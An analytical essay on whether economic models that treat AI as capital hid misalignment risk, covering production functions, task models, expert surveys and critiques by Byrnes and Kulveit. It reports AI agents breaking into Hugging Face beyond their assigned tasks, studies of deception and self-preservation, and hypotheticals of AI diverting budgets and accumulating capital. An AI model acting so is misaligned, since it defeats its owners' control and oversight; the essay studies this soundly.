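# Did treating AI as a factor of production hide misalignment risk from economists?

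## Background: inputs, owners and aims in an economic model

Economists who study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use mathematical models of production and income. In most of these models, AI is a factor of production, an input, such as labour or capital, that earns a payment for its contribution to output. AI counts either as a kind of machine or as extra labour whose pay goes to the AI's owners. Critics, some of them economists, object that an input in these models has no aims of its own. They argue that modelling AI this way kept the profession from seeing misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers, owners or users did not intend.

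One half of a standard economic model describes how inputs are turned into output, and the other describes the people who own the inputs and spend the income.

### How inputs earn their pay

Labour is work, usually counted in hours. Capital consists of produced inputs, such as machines and buildings. People can accumulate it, and it earns income for its owners. Statisticians usually measure the stock of capital as past investment minus depreciation, the part that has worn out. In the United States, that stock has stayed at roughly three years of output since the late 1920s, apart from fluctuations around the Great Depression, according to *A framework for macroeconomics*, a chapter of a current doctoral textbook.

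A production function is a formula giving the output obtainable from given amounts of each input. The most common one carries the names of Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who developed it in the second quarter of the twentieth century. A simple version is

Y = K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. (The full version also multiplies by a term for technology and skill, which here equals one.) Suppose an economy has 100 machines and 100 workers. Output is then 100 units. Add one machine and output rises to about 100.3. Add one worker instead and it rises to about 100.7. Economists call these increments the marginal products of capital and labour.

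Under competition, each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output. If a machine rented for less than 0.3 units, firms would bid for more machines and push the rent up. If it rented for more, they would return machines until the rent fell. The rent therefore settles at 0.3 per machine and, by the same reasoning, the wage settles at 0.7 per worker. With a hundred machines and a hundred workers, capital owners receive 30 of the 100 units of income and workers receive 70, leaving no pure profit. Cottrell (2019) derives the general result in *The Cobb–Douglas Production Function* that, with this formula and perfect competition, the exponents are the income shares.

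The shares hold whatever the amounts of the inputs. Double the machines to 200 and output rises only to about 123, because each additional machine adds less than the one before. The rent on a machine drops from 0.3 to about 0.18, the wage climbs from 0.7 to about 0.86, and the split is still 30 to 70. In this economy, then, more machines make workers better off. (Models of automation, in which machines can take over the workers' tasks, need not have that result.)

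The numbers are stylised. Cottrell puts employees' share of US national income at between 0.61 and 0.68 from 1960 to 2017, and says it would be a serious stretch to suppose that the US economy fits the textbook picture of perfect competition. The formula itself is also disputed. In the 1950s, economists at Cambridge in England and at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts, fought over whether a production function for a whole economy exists. *A framework for macroeconomics* concludes that the English side was right about existence, because the conditions for such a function are extremely narrow, and, more tentatively, that MIT was right about usefulness. Economists have long used the formula because it accounts for the growth data fairly well, even though they know it is strictly wrong. The critics' complaint that a production function leaves something out therefore carries little weight unless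 the omission matters for the question at hand.

### Who in the model wants something

Households make up the other half of the model. A household here is a person or family that has preferences, owns the inputs, receives the income and decides how to spend it. QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Competitive Equilibrium*, an online lecture on the standard growth model, describes a cycle in which the household rents its labour and capital to a firm each period. The firm produces, pays a wage and a rent, and sells its output back to the household. The household then divides its income between consumption and new capital.

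A household's preferences are represented by a utility function, a formula that ranks possible streams of consumption and usually counts later consumption a little less than earlier consumption. In an economy with 100 machines, households that receive 100 units of income might consume 85 and invest 15. If 10 machines wear out over the year, the next year begins with 105. So the number of machines depends on what people want and how patient they are.

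Capital, K, is only a quantity. The model has no term for what the machines would prefer, and they make no decisions in it. Labor, L, is also a quantity, but a person supplies it. *Dynamic competitive equilibrium*, a later chapter of the same doctoral textbook, subtracts a term for the burden of working from the household's utility, so the household weighs each further hour of work against what the wage will buy. A worker therefore enters the model both as an input and as somebody with aims, while a machine enters only as an input.

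Firms also have an aim, which is to maximise profit. That makes a firm an economic agent, the term for anything a model represents as choosing in pursuit of an objective. But the firm's aim comes from its owners. In *Capital Accumulation by Firms*, Mukoyama (2025) admits that households renting machines to firms is a fiction, since modern firms own much of their capital, and tests whether this matters by comparing it with two other arrangements. In one, households run their own firms directly. In the other, households hold shares, and the firms own the capital and try to maximise their stock market value. All three lead to the same investment and consumption. In the version with shares, the firm weighs future dividends by its shareholders' utility function, so its objective is derived from theirs. Mukoyama warns that the equivalence may fail once taxes or financial constraints are included,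 but without such frictions, every aim in this private economy comes from a household.

The simplest version of the market in *Dynamic competitive equilibrium* also assumes that contracts are fully enforceable, meaning everyone always delivers what they promised. It excludes theft and evasion by anyone.

Such a model usually treats AI as an input. The economist Anton Korinek gives an example in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US economics institute. He considers AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Human-level intelligence can then be reproduced like machines, the line between intelligent machines and ordinary capital blurs, and labour is no longer the scarce input that holds back growth. Wages may collapse while output grows more than tenfold. This AI matches a human worker in ability, but the model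 treats it as a machine rather than as part of a household, as a worker would be.

### Misalignment and the things people confuse it with

Take a freight company that uses an AI system to plan its routes and buy its fuel. Things could go badly in at least three ways:

- (a) The owner tells the system to falsify the company's safety records, and it does. This is misuse.
- (b) The system does exactly what the owner wants, and does it so well that the company drives out its rivals and the owner becomes enormously rich. This is inequality. If a few such owners go on to dominate markets or politics, it is also concentration of power, the gathering of wealth or political control in the hands of a few people or organisations.
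- (c) The owner asks for cheaper deliveries, and the system spends part of the fuel budget on renting computers for a project that nobody at the company asked for. This is misalignment.

Alignment is always relative to a particular party. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. By that definition, the system that falsifies records and the system that makes its owner rich are both aligned with their owners, however much the first harms everyone else. Only the case in which the fuel money goes astray involves an aim that no person holds.

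Other classifications draw roughly the same lines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports a common division into misuse, misalignment and structural risks. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a notice from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) about a large international review of AI safety, lists malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on the labour market. A single event can fall into more than one category, since a criminal's AI system might also go beyond the criminal's orders. The categories still need different remedies. A tax on the freight owner's fortune, for example, would address inequality but not the missing fuel money.

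Misalignment has already caused damage outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

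Loss of control is a further step, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them. Definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), on the dangers of putting AI agents in charge of AI research, counts temporary losses as well as permanent ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that the systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this stricter definition. A break-in that ends within days could qualify under the looser definition but probably not under the stricter one.

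Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. If the freight company noticed the odd payments, cancelled them and switched the system off, it would have kept control of a misaligned system. Uuk and colleagues make the general point that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control. People can also lose control without any system resisting them. Under competitive pressure, or out of trust, they hand over one decision after another until the whole process is too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Uuk and colleagues call this passive loss of control, as opposed to the active kind, in which a system works against human oversight.

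There is little evidence on how likely the active kind is. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties that could lead to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They were grading the evidence and did not estimate a probability. The grade is low mainly because the experiments were artificial and their results may not carry over to real use, though for most of the properties the results pointed towards the danger. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, about a year before the break-in at Hugging Face.

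### Three claims in one question

The claim that treating AI as a factor of production hid misalignment from economists can mean three different things, and people who argue about it often switch between them.

The claim that treating AI as a factor of production hid misalignment risk can mean that the models cannot express misalignment. This is a mathematical claim that anyone can check by trying to write such a model. The formula K^0.3 × L^0.7 has no term for a machine's aims. The general method can include them, because an economist who follows *Dynamic competitive equilibrium* begins by listing agents with their objectives and constraints, and those agents need not be human. So the claim looks right for many particular models but doubtful for economics as a whole. How doubtful depends on whether economists can add an AI with its own objective and still learn something from the result.

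The claim that the models hid misalignment risk can also mean that economists overlooked it because of the models. This historical claim needs evidence both that economists overlooked misalignment and that the models were the reason. Economists may instead have doubted that AI would ever become capable enough for its aims to matter, or they may have considered the problem a job for computer scientists. Korinek's work complicates the simple form of the claim. In the same NBER summary that places intelligent machines beside capital, he includes AI safety in a research agenda for economists and ends by calling the alignment of AI with human values one of the most valuable things they could work on. His example shows that someone can use these models and still see the problem, but he is one unusually engaged economist, so it is little evidence of what the rest of the profession saw.

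Finally, it can mean that economists drew other people's attention away from misalignment. This is a claim about influence on governments, journalists and AI researchers, and it could be true or false regardless of the other two. Economists might have understood misalignment but written about wages because governments asked them about wages. Or the whole profession might have missed misalignment without affecting the wider debate, if nobody outside was listening. Evidence has to come largely from outside economics, from what policymakers and AI researchers worried about before and after economists joined the discussion.

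## The critique, premise by premise

Two recent essays by AI safety researchers make the critique. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argued that economics courses teach ideas that work well for most purposes but badly for thinking about future AI. He means a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company, carrying out research, learning a new skill, or operating an unfamiliar robot after a little practice. He calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term others use more loosely, and he said that no such system existed when he wrote.

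Byrnes's main complaint is about the words "labour" and "capital". The visible difference between them is that labour is human and capital is not. But he argues that economists attach further assumptions to the words without noticing, such as that a machine waits for somebody to use it and has no ambitions. An AGI could look for work, start a business or join a coup, which makes it more like a worker than a machine. A student who has learned that everything non-human is capital will still put it in the same category as injection-moulding machines. People who have seen films about robots, or read about colonialism, ask what the newcomers will want and who will have the hard power, but Byrnes thinks economics courses train people out of asking these questions.

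He adds that textbooks focus on trade that benefits both sides and neglect cases where the stronger side does best by killing the weaker and taking its property. The essay's other two points are about growth. The first is that the market for AGI would never settle at an equilibrium price, because a bigger workforce keeps finding new work to do while a mass-produced good keeps getting cheaper. The second is that GDP is a poor measure of how much the world has changed. Both could be right even if every AI system were perfectly obedient, so they have little bearing on misalignment.

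In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI alignment, published a broader version. An economic model, on his account, squeezes a very complicated world into perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually correct. The hard part is choosing what to keep, and economists make that choice with assumptions so familiar that nobody writes them down. He asks anyone who models a future with AGI to answer four questions:

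- Are the AI systems agents?
- How does the model treat their consumption?
- Do they own capital?
- What system of government goes with this economy?

Kulveit argues that if an AI system spends resources on its own goals, economists should probably count that as consumption, but their models count only what people consume. He also doubts that people's preferences would stay fixed. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants, sometimes just by pointing out consequences, and an AI far more capable than we are might do the same to adults. He cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity and Philip Trammell's writing about wealth in the next century as examples of work that leaves out such questions. His main example of an economist who avoids the mistake is Anton Korinek.

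Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics in Warsaw who has spent most of his career on growth theory, read both essays and agreed with both. Neither essay lays the argument out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Economic models sort inputs into labour, which people with preferences supply, and capital, which people own and which has no preferences.
2. Economists put AI with capital, or count it as labour whose pay goes to its owner.
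3. An input without an objective cannot be misaligned inside the model.
4. Because misalignment did not appear in their models, economists concluded that it was not a problem, or never thought about it.

Anyone can check steps 1 to 3 by reading the models. Most of the dispute is about step 4, which concerns what economists were thinking.

### Does the line between labour and capital hold?

Economists blurred this line long ago by calling skills and education human capital, because people invest time and money in them and then earn a return for years, much as they would on a machine. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that AI belongs with human capital rather than with machinery.

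Calling AI human capital would change less than it seems to. The concept blurs the difference between things people can accumulate and things they cannot, but the critique depends on whether an input comes with a person. A surgeon's training comes with the surgeon, who has preferences, spends the income and can refuse to operate. If AI is like the training without the surgeon, then calling it human capital leaves out its aims just as much as calling it a machine does.

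Kulveit raises the more awkward case of whether slaves in a slave economy count as labour or capital, since they have aims of their own but are legally somebody's property. Byrnes used the same example in an exchange with a reader. An accountant would presumably have entered slaves' food as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If the law then turned the slaves into paid workers, the same food would become household consumption, and measured GDP would jump although nobody ate anything different. Whether the accounts treat a being with aims as a mere input therefore depends on its legal status, which supports the critics. But economic history also already contains inputs that resisted their owners, so the idea should not be foreign to economists.

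The idea is also familiar to economists when the input is an employee. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims when theirs differ and you cannot see or enforce everything they do. If the freight company's fuel buyer were a person, an economist would immediately ask who checks the receipts. When the buyer is software counted as capital, nothing in the model prompts that question. Classifying AI as capital therefore influences which of their own tools economists think of using.

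Growiec proposes dividing inputs into those that do physical work and those that process information. The driver's muscles then belong with the truck, and the planner's brain belongs with the route-planning program. This removes the puzzle of whether AI is labour or capital, but it does not by itself give the program any aims. A modeller who wanted them would still have to add them.

### Do economists put AI on the side without preferences?

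Economic analyses often assume that AI's income goes to its owners, even when they also assume extremely capable AI. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, asks whether goods that need a human performer, such as concerts, could keep labour's share of income up. It considers machines that can do everything people can and that outnumber them. The owners of these machines then collect more income than human workers do, just as the world's non-Italians collectively earn more than its Italians. The comparison works as arithmetic, but non-Italians spend their own money, whereas these machines hand everything they earn to somebody else.

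Some economists don't put AI in a single category. Tyler Cowen, for instance, has written that the economics of AI is not well described as more labour, more capital or higher total factor productivity (the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain), although it is partly each of these. This is sensible about growth, but it doesn't help much with misalignment, because none of the three accounts for a machine having its own aims.

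The classification also describes the present well. Companies own their AI systems, and customers pay the companies. On these grounds, one reader in a discussion of Byrnes's essay objected that anyone who wants to treat AI systems as consumers should show that the systems make spending decisions independently of their owners. If that proves difficult, the reader thought, the conventional approach is probably still the most useful.

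The objection has weakened somewhat since then. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used computing time for an attack outside their assigned tasks, so AI systems can clearly direct resources to purposes their owners did not choose. That is still far from earning an income and keeping it. Treating AI as owned capital is fine in a study of the economy in 2026. The critics are mostly concerned with studies of 2050, where treating AI this way amounts to predicting that people will still be in control.

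### What can a model without machine aims still get right?

An input without an objective cannot be misaligned, almost by definition. But a model that treats AI as such an input can still record the damage from misalignment. In the background section's example, 100 machines and 100 workers produce 100 units of output. If the machines divert five units to some project of their own, an economist who measures only what reaches people finds output of 95, and she lowers the formula's technology term from 1 to 0.95 to fit.

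She would have made the same adjustment if the machines had become 5% less efficient. But more capable machines would fix inefficiency, while they might make diversion worse. The formula doesn't distinguish the two cases, and it gives her no reason to expect the five units to become ten.

Economists can reasonably reply that every model leaves things out on purpose. Someone studying the effect of automation on wages can hold alignment fixed, as she holds the climate and the risk of war fixed, without denying that they matter. Kulveit accepts this and has no objection to a narrow model if its makers say clearly where it stops applying. He objects when a narrow model circulates as a forecast of the whole future, usually because the summaries and tweets reach more people than the caveats do.

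He illustrates the danger with a calculation. If an analysis assumes away ten considerations that could each reverse its result, and the usual assumption about each has a 60% chance of being right, then all ten are right only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). This overstates the danger because it treats the ten assumptions as independent and counts the analysis as wrong if any one of them is wrong, even though that one may not reverse the result.

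So it matters which conclusion the critique targets. One reader asked Kulveit for a model whose conclusions fail once some AI systems consume or influence what people want. The reader thought that forecasts of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income for workers, would still hold. Kulveit replied that he had not wanted to dissect individual works, and linked to AI-written critiques of the Acemoglu and Trammell pieces.

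A simple example could have shown why it matters who receives the machines' income. In the textbook economy, machines earn 30 units and workers earn 70. This year's wage is 0.7 per worker whether the machines' owners receive the 30 units or the machines keep them, so the difference doesn't matter for a study of this year's wages. It does matter for a plan to support displaced workers by taxing the owners, because if the machines keep the 30 units, the owners have received nothing to tax.

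### Did the models cause economists to overlook the problem?

Nothing so far shows that economists failed to see misalignment, let alone that production functions were the reason. The direct evidence is mostly testimony. Byrnes relies on conversations with economists and on their writing, including that of prominent professors. He blames the formal models less than the reflexes economists develop over years of studying how economies have behaved. Growiec reports that his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool people control, and he says their worldview allows only for gradual effects. Another economist in the discussion thought the economists around them understood the possible consequences of AI less well than random people did.

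Testimony from inside the profession deserves some weight. But these economists chose to comment on a forum where worry about AI is common, and they are describing colleagues who were not there to answer.

A critic of Byrnes's essay argued that economists leave out AI systems that launch coups or look for jobs because they do not expect AI to have such abilities or inclinations. This explanation is simpler because it does not require economists to confuse AI with machinery. Byrnes replied that he has little quarrel with economists who say that AGI would have extraordinary consequences but is a long way off, though he objects if they present this as obvious, since AI specialists disagree about it. He was writing about economists who do not consider AGI even a possibility. They have learned that certain things never happen in real economies. Because AGI would make those things happen, they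 treat the idea of AGI as absurd, when they should conclude that their rule about economies has an exception.

This distinction is real but hard to apply from the outside, because both kinds of economist write the same papers. Byrnes granted that he might be mistaken about particular people's thinking. He also said that many computer scientists, neuroscientists and people building AI are deeply mistaken about AGI. In his view, soldiers tend to see AGI as another weapon, and specialists in language models tend to see it as another language model.

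That concession weakens the historical claim. Neuroscientists do not learn about machines from the Cobb–Douglas formula, so if they dismiss AGI about as often as economists do, a general reluctance to believe in it explains most of what Byrnes observed. Economics training would then at most shape the form that reluctance takes. To show that the economic models had their own effect, we would want evidence that economists view AGI differently from other well-informed people.

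### How economists compare with other experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it does almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants also forecast the economy under each scenario, so their expectations about AI progress can be separated from their views on how capable AI would affect the economy.

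The percentages for AI progress below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The institute runs surveys of this kind and did much of the work on this one.

| Group | Average chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Median forecast of yearly US growth in 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 5.3% |
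| Superforecasters | 55% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 4.5% |

The economists' views on AI capabilities were almost the same as the AI experts'. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, so most did not expect it, but nobody else did either. This counts against the idea that economists ignore misalignment because they are unusually sceptical about AI.

The difference appears when all four groups have to assume rapid AI progress. Economists then forecast the lowest growth. They also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of US wealth by 2050, and labour force participation (the share of adults in work or looking for it) to fall to 55%. These are large changes, but each has a precedent in the last century. Karger and colleagues conclude that disagreement among experts comes mainly from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less from beliefs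 about how fast AI will improve.

Byrnes and Kulveit could fairly claim some support here, since they predict that economists will accept a description of extraordinary machines and then forecast a fairly ordinary economy. But the economists based their forecasts on slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, and ageing populations. These are arguments about how economies work, and they could be right. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between groups, which would be surprising if training in economics were decisive. Some economists mentioned existential risk from AI in their written explanations, so they, at least, had not overlooked it.

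The survey has limits that matter for this question. The recruiters drew mainly on economists who study AI, growth or technology, and the survey took about eight hours to complete. Only two of the 69 participants came from the group of well-known economists, the people Byrnes complains about most. The survey also included no questions about misalignment. The main outcomes were growth, productivity, labour force participation and inequality, and the six policies on offer included retraining, a basic income and a large public programme to speed up AI. Those are natural topics for a survey about the economy, but an economist who worried about misalignment could say so only in the comments.

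The same institute did ask about catastrophe in another project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey of May and June 2026, in which experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates cover every way AI might cause mass death, including deliberate use by people, so the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment alone must be lower.

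The published summary pools all the experts, so it doesn't show what the economists alone think. According to a machine-written summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's first results, the differences between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts were statistically small. If their views on catastrophe are also that similar, a typical economist on the panel regards AI as seriously dangerous in the rapid scenario. This inference is weak, though, because the early results were mainly about the pace and effects of progress.

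The answers on AI progress may also not reflect exactly what participants believed, because the economic survey asked them to predict which scenario a panel of experts would later pick as the best match. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the panel, after an error involving a similarly framed question. The similarity between economists' and AI experts' answers probably still holds, since both groups answered the same question, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

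### Journals, and the demand for a model

An economist might see the danger and still have good reason not to write about it. Growiec's *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* describes what happened to a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner on economic growth and the probability of human extinction from AI. Conference and seminar audiences received it well, with no real pushback. Journal editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. *Futures*, a journal for the study of the future, said the topic was outside its scope.

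When a journal finally sent the paper out for review, the referees objected that its probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support, that it defined alignment without giving a practical way to achieve it, and that it assumed an AI takeover could never be reversed. Growiec found these objections exasperating. He points out that nobody can measure how often humanity goes extinct, and that the paper's main result, that more spending on safety is worthwhile, holds in most circumstances even if the probability of extinction is very small.

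His answer on the probabilities is convincing. The referee's objection about reversibility is stronger, because how much a society should pay to avoid a disaster depends partly on whether it could recover.

Growiec's broader explanation is that journals prefer empirical work, and data on AI are out of date by the time anyone has analysed them. He suspects that extinction also frightens editors as a subject. In his comments on Kulveit's essay, he adds that referees dislike unfamiliar set-ups, so small changes to an established model are much easier to publish. This is one author's account of his own rejections, and good journals reject most submissions for many different reasons. Some work of this kind does get published. *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) made an economic case about the danger in a peer-reviewed journal, and Growiec credits Chad Jones of Stanford with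 getting a warning into a leading economics journal.

Still, economists who heard the argument in seminars had no trouble following it, despite the gap in journal coverage. If that is typical, the standard treatment of AI did harm mostly by setting what counts as a normal paper, and much less by limiting what economists could imagine. Growiec worries that the public might take the gap to mean that economists as a body dismiss the risk.

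In 2023 Cowen also demanded that people who fear AI set out their case in a formal model and publish it. The request has merit because someone who writes down a model has to specify the AI's goals, what it can do and what might stop it, and vague fears often stop being convincing once they are spelled out. Some people who share the fears agree that academic publishing has improved thinking about existential risk, because it exposes arguments to strict reviewers who do not already believe them.

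Kulveit's essay offers an answer to Cowen, although it isn't directed at him. There are so many possible economic models that an economist with different intuitions can usually find mathematics to support them. A model of catastrophe would then show that someone had chosen assumptions that lead to catastrophe, and people would still have to argue about those assumptions. Byrnes would add that the reassuring side must defend its assumptions too. He complains that Acemoglu's ten-year forecast depends on AI developers inventing nothing far beyond today's language models, an assumption he says Acemoglu should have stated at the start of the paper. Growiec and Prettner did roughly what Cowen asked, with the results described above.

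Cowen's demand for a formal model is also about the closest thing to a documented case of step 4. Although asking for a model doesn't amount to concluding that the danger is unreal, anyone who counts the lack of one against the fear is treating what economists have formalised as a guide to what is likely. The critics say economists do this all the time without saying so.

### A test that separates the explanations

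Low expectations of AI, modelling habits, pressure from journals and a deliberate choice of scope could each lead economists to write little about misalignment. These explanations lead to different predictions about economists who do assume human-level AI.

- If economists leave misalignment out because they expect little of AI, it should turn up once they assume AI that can do everything. Nothing then stands between them and the question of what such a system might want.
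- If they leave it out because they think of machines as capital, it should stay missing, and they should not remark on its absence.
- If journals are the obstacle, the same people should omit it from their papers and bring it up in books, talks and essays.
- If they are holding alignment fixed on purpose, they should say so somewhere near the start.

The rapid scenario in the survey by Karger and colleagues was a weak form of this test, because it had economists assume very capable AI, and some of them then raised existential risk unprompted. Published models are better evidence, since modelers had time to decide what to include and space to explain it. In the central argument of Forethought's essay, machines can do everything that people can, and the machines' owners still receive the income. Assuming human-level AI is evidently not enough to make modelers include the AI's own aims.

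## Who owns the machines and who spends their income

Economists can assume machines that do everything without asking what goals the machines have, because their models rely on the human ownership assumption, which is that all income earned by AI goes to people, who decide how to spend it. Economists rarely state this assumption. It usually follows from calling AI "capital", because households own all the capital in a standard model.

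### The task model

Most of the economics of automation builds on the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo put into its best-known form in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). A Cobb–Douglas formula fixes the income shares of labour and capital from the outset. The task model explains where the shares come from, by dividing production into tasks and working out who does each one:

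1. Line up the tasks, starting with those that suit machines best and ending with those that suit people best.
2. Mark a boundary. Machines can do any task below it, and only people can do the tasks above it.
3. For each task below the boundary, firms use whichever is cheaper, a machine or a worker.
4. Automation moves the boundary up, so machines can do tasks that used to need people.
5. Meanwhile, new tasks that only people can do may appear at the far end of the line, which gives displaced workers somewhere to go.

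The race in the title is between automation and the invention of new tasks.

Suppose production takes ten tasks and buyers spend a tenth of their money on each. Machines do three of the tasks and workers do the other seven, so 30% of income goes to machine owners and 70% to workers. With 100 machines, 100 workers and 100 units of output, this is the textbook economy from the background section.

Now engineers work out how to automate a fourth task, which a machine does exactly as well as a worker. Firms switch to machines because they are cheaper. The 100 machines now cover four tasks, and the 100 workers do the remaining six. Output rises to about 106.4. Machine owners receive four-tenths of that, or 42.6, and workers receive 63.8, down from 70. Automating another task can therefore hurt workers, even though adding machines never does in the textbook economy. For wages not to fall in this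 example, a machine would have to do the fourth task about two and a half times as well as a worker.

Economists still use the model regularly. Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply it to US growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a draft they call very preliminary. They find that automation has helped mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines.

None of the five steps depends on what a machine would choose to do. A firm assigns the machine to a task and pays the machine's owner. In the example, people receive all 106.4 units, either as owners or as workers.

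### Where AI's income goes

Later models let the machines do more but still assume that the machines have owners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage of automation and let it take over research as well as production, to see whether growth could explode. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity. Wages can keep rising forever if there are always enough harder tasks left for people, but if human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. In both models AI is capital that does the work of labour, and its earnings are a return on capital.

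*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first circulated in 2024) uses tasks to forecast AI's effect on productivity over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that AI saves money one task at a time. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how local productivity gains add up, to calculate the effect on the whole economy. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected 5% of tasks and cut their cost by 14%, productivity would rise by 0.7%. Acemoglu estimates a rise of at most 0.66% over the decade.

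This paper treats AI as a cheaper way to do tasks. Acemoglu expects it to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour, but he traces that income only as far as the owners. He also allows for harmful new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, but this is misuse rather than misalignment because somebody intends the manipulation. The assumption that humans own the AI has little effect on a forecast like this one, since AI earns a small part of total income and an AI system that wasted its budget would appear only as a smaller cost saving.

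It does much more work once AI earns nearly everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, takes the task model all the way to AGI, which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn compute (computing power) into any kind of useful work. For each task, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute needed to replace one worker. Restrepo then separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work such as hospitality or live performance, which doesn't. He proves that as compute becomes abundant, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If all work is of this kind, total output becomes

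Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute.

Suppose there are 100 workers and replacing each one would take 2 units of compute, so H is 200. If the economy also has 200 units of actual compute, workers earn half of all income. If compute then grows to 19,800 units, workers earn 1% and the owners of compute earn the other 99%. Each worker's wage is 2A in both cases, so workers are no poorer than before.

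The machines' income has gone to the owners of the compute. In his July 2025 draft, Restrepo wrote that income flows to those who "own or control" computational resources. An AI system might well control compute that it doesn't own, but he does not explore the distinction, and the later version of the passage mentions only owners.

Two other parts of the chapter depend on people staying in charge. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include decision making, policing and national security, and he expects autonomous AI systems to do most bottleneck work eventually. The owners would then rely on AI systems they own to protect their property.

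Restrepo also proves that AGI cannot lower total wages as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so the AGI economy has to pay them at least that much. If land is scarce too, the zone has to compete for it and the proof no longer holds. Restrepo answers that people would still gain overall, because they own the land as well. This is right if they keep the land, but an economist who doubted that they would could accept every equation about production and still have to reject the conclusion.

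*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster, leaves more decisions to machines than any of the other works, but the machines always decide on someone else's behalf. Because machines start companies, entrepreneurs become property that families hand down. AI advisers make all the investment decisions, and everyone with the same budget gets equally good advice. Robot owners' share of income rises to 100%. A footnote describes a version in which the state owns all the capital and AI entrepreneurs compete with one another, while people vote and choose what to consume but make no production decisions.

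The essay's main conclusion is that inequality among people grows when nearly all income comes from capital. Those who save the largest share of their income get richer faster than everyone else, and eventually the most patient families own almost everything.

The same arithmetic would apply to an AI system that held some capital. Suppose people own 99% of the machines and AI systems own 1%. Machines earn 20% of their value each year. People spend half of this and reinvest half, so their stock grows by 10% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, so theirs grows by 20%. After 53 years, the AI systems own more than half of all the machines through reinvestment alone.

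Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point without the numbers in *Dos Capital*, a reply on his blog. He notes that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to hold a growing share of wealth but never consider AI systems as holders. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit gives another reason to expect the human share to shrink towards zero. Rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital, investors can't buy a bit of everything, and the AI systems will know first which kinds are worth owning. Trammell and Patel could answer that everyone will have an excellent AI adviser, but that helps only if the adviser puts the client's interests first, which the critics doubt.

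### When people command 85 out of 100

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, and buyers pay 60 of these for AI services and 40 for everything else. If people receive all 60, they decide how all 100 units are used. If AI systems direct a quarter of the 60, or 15 units, to aims of their own, people decide how the other 85 are used, while measured output stays at 100.

The owners may still have legal title to the 60 while the AI systems spend the 15 through the owners' accounts. An economist who looked only at wages and output would find nothing wrong, because the factories are as busy as before.

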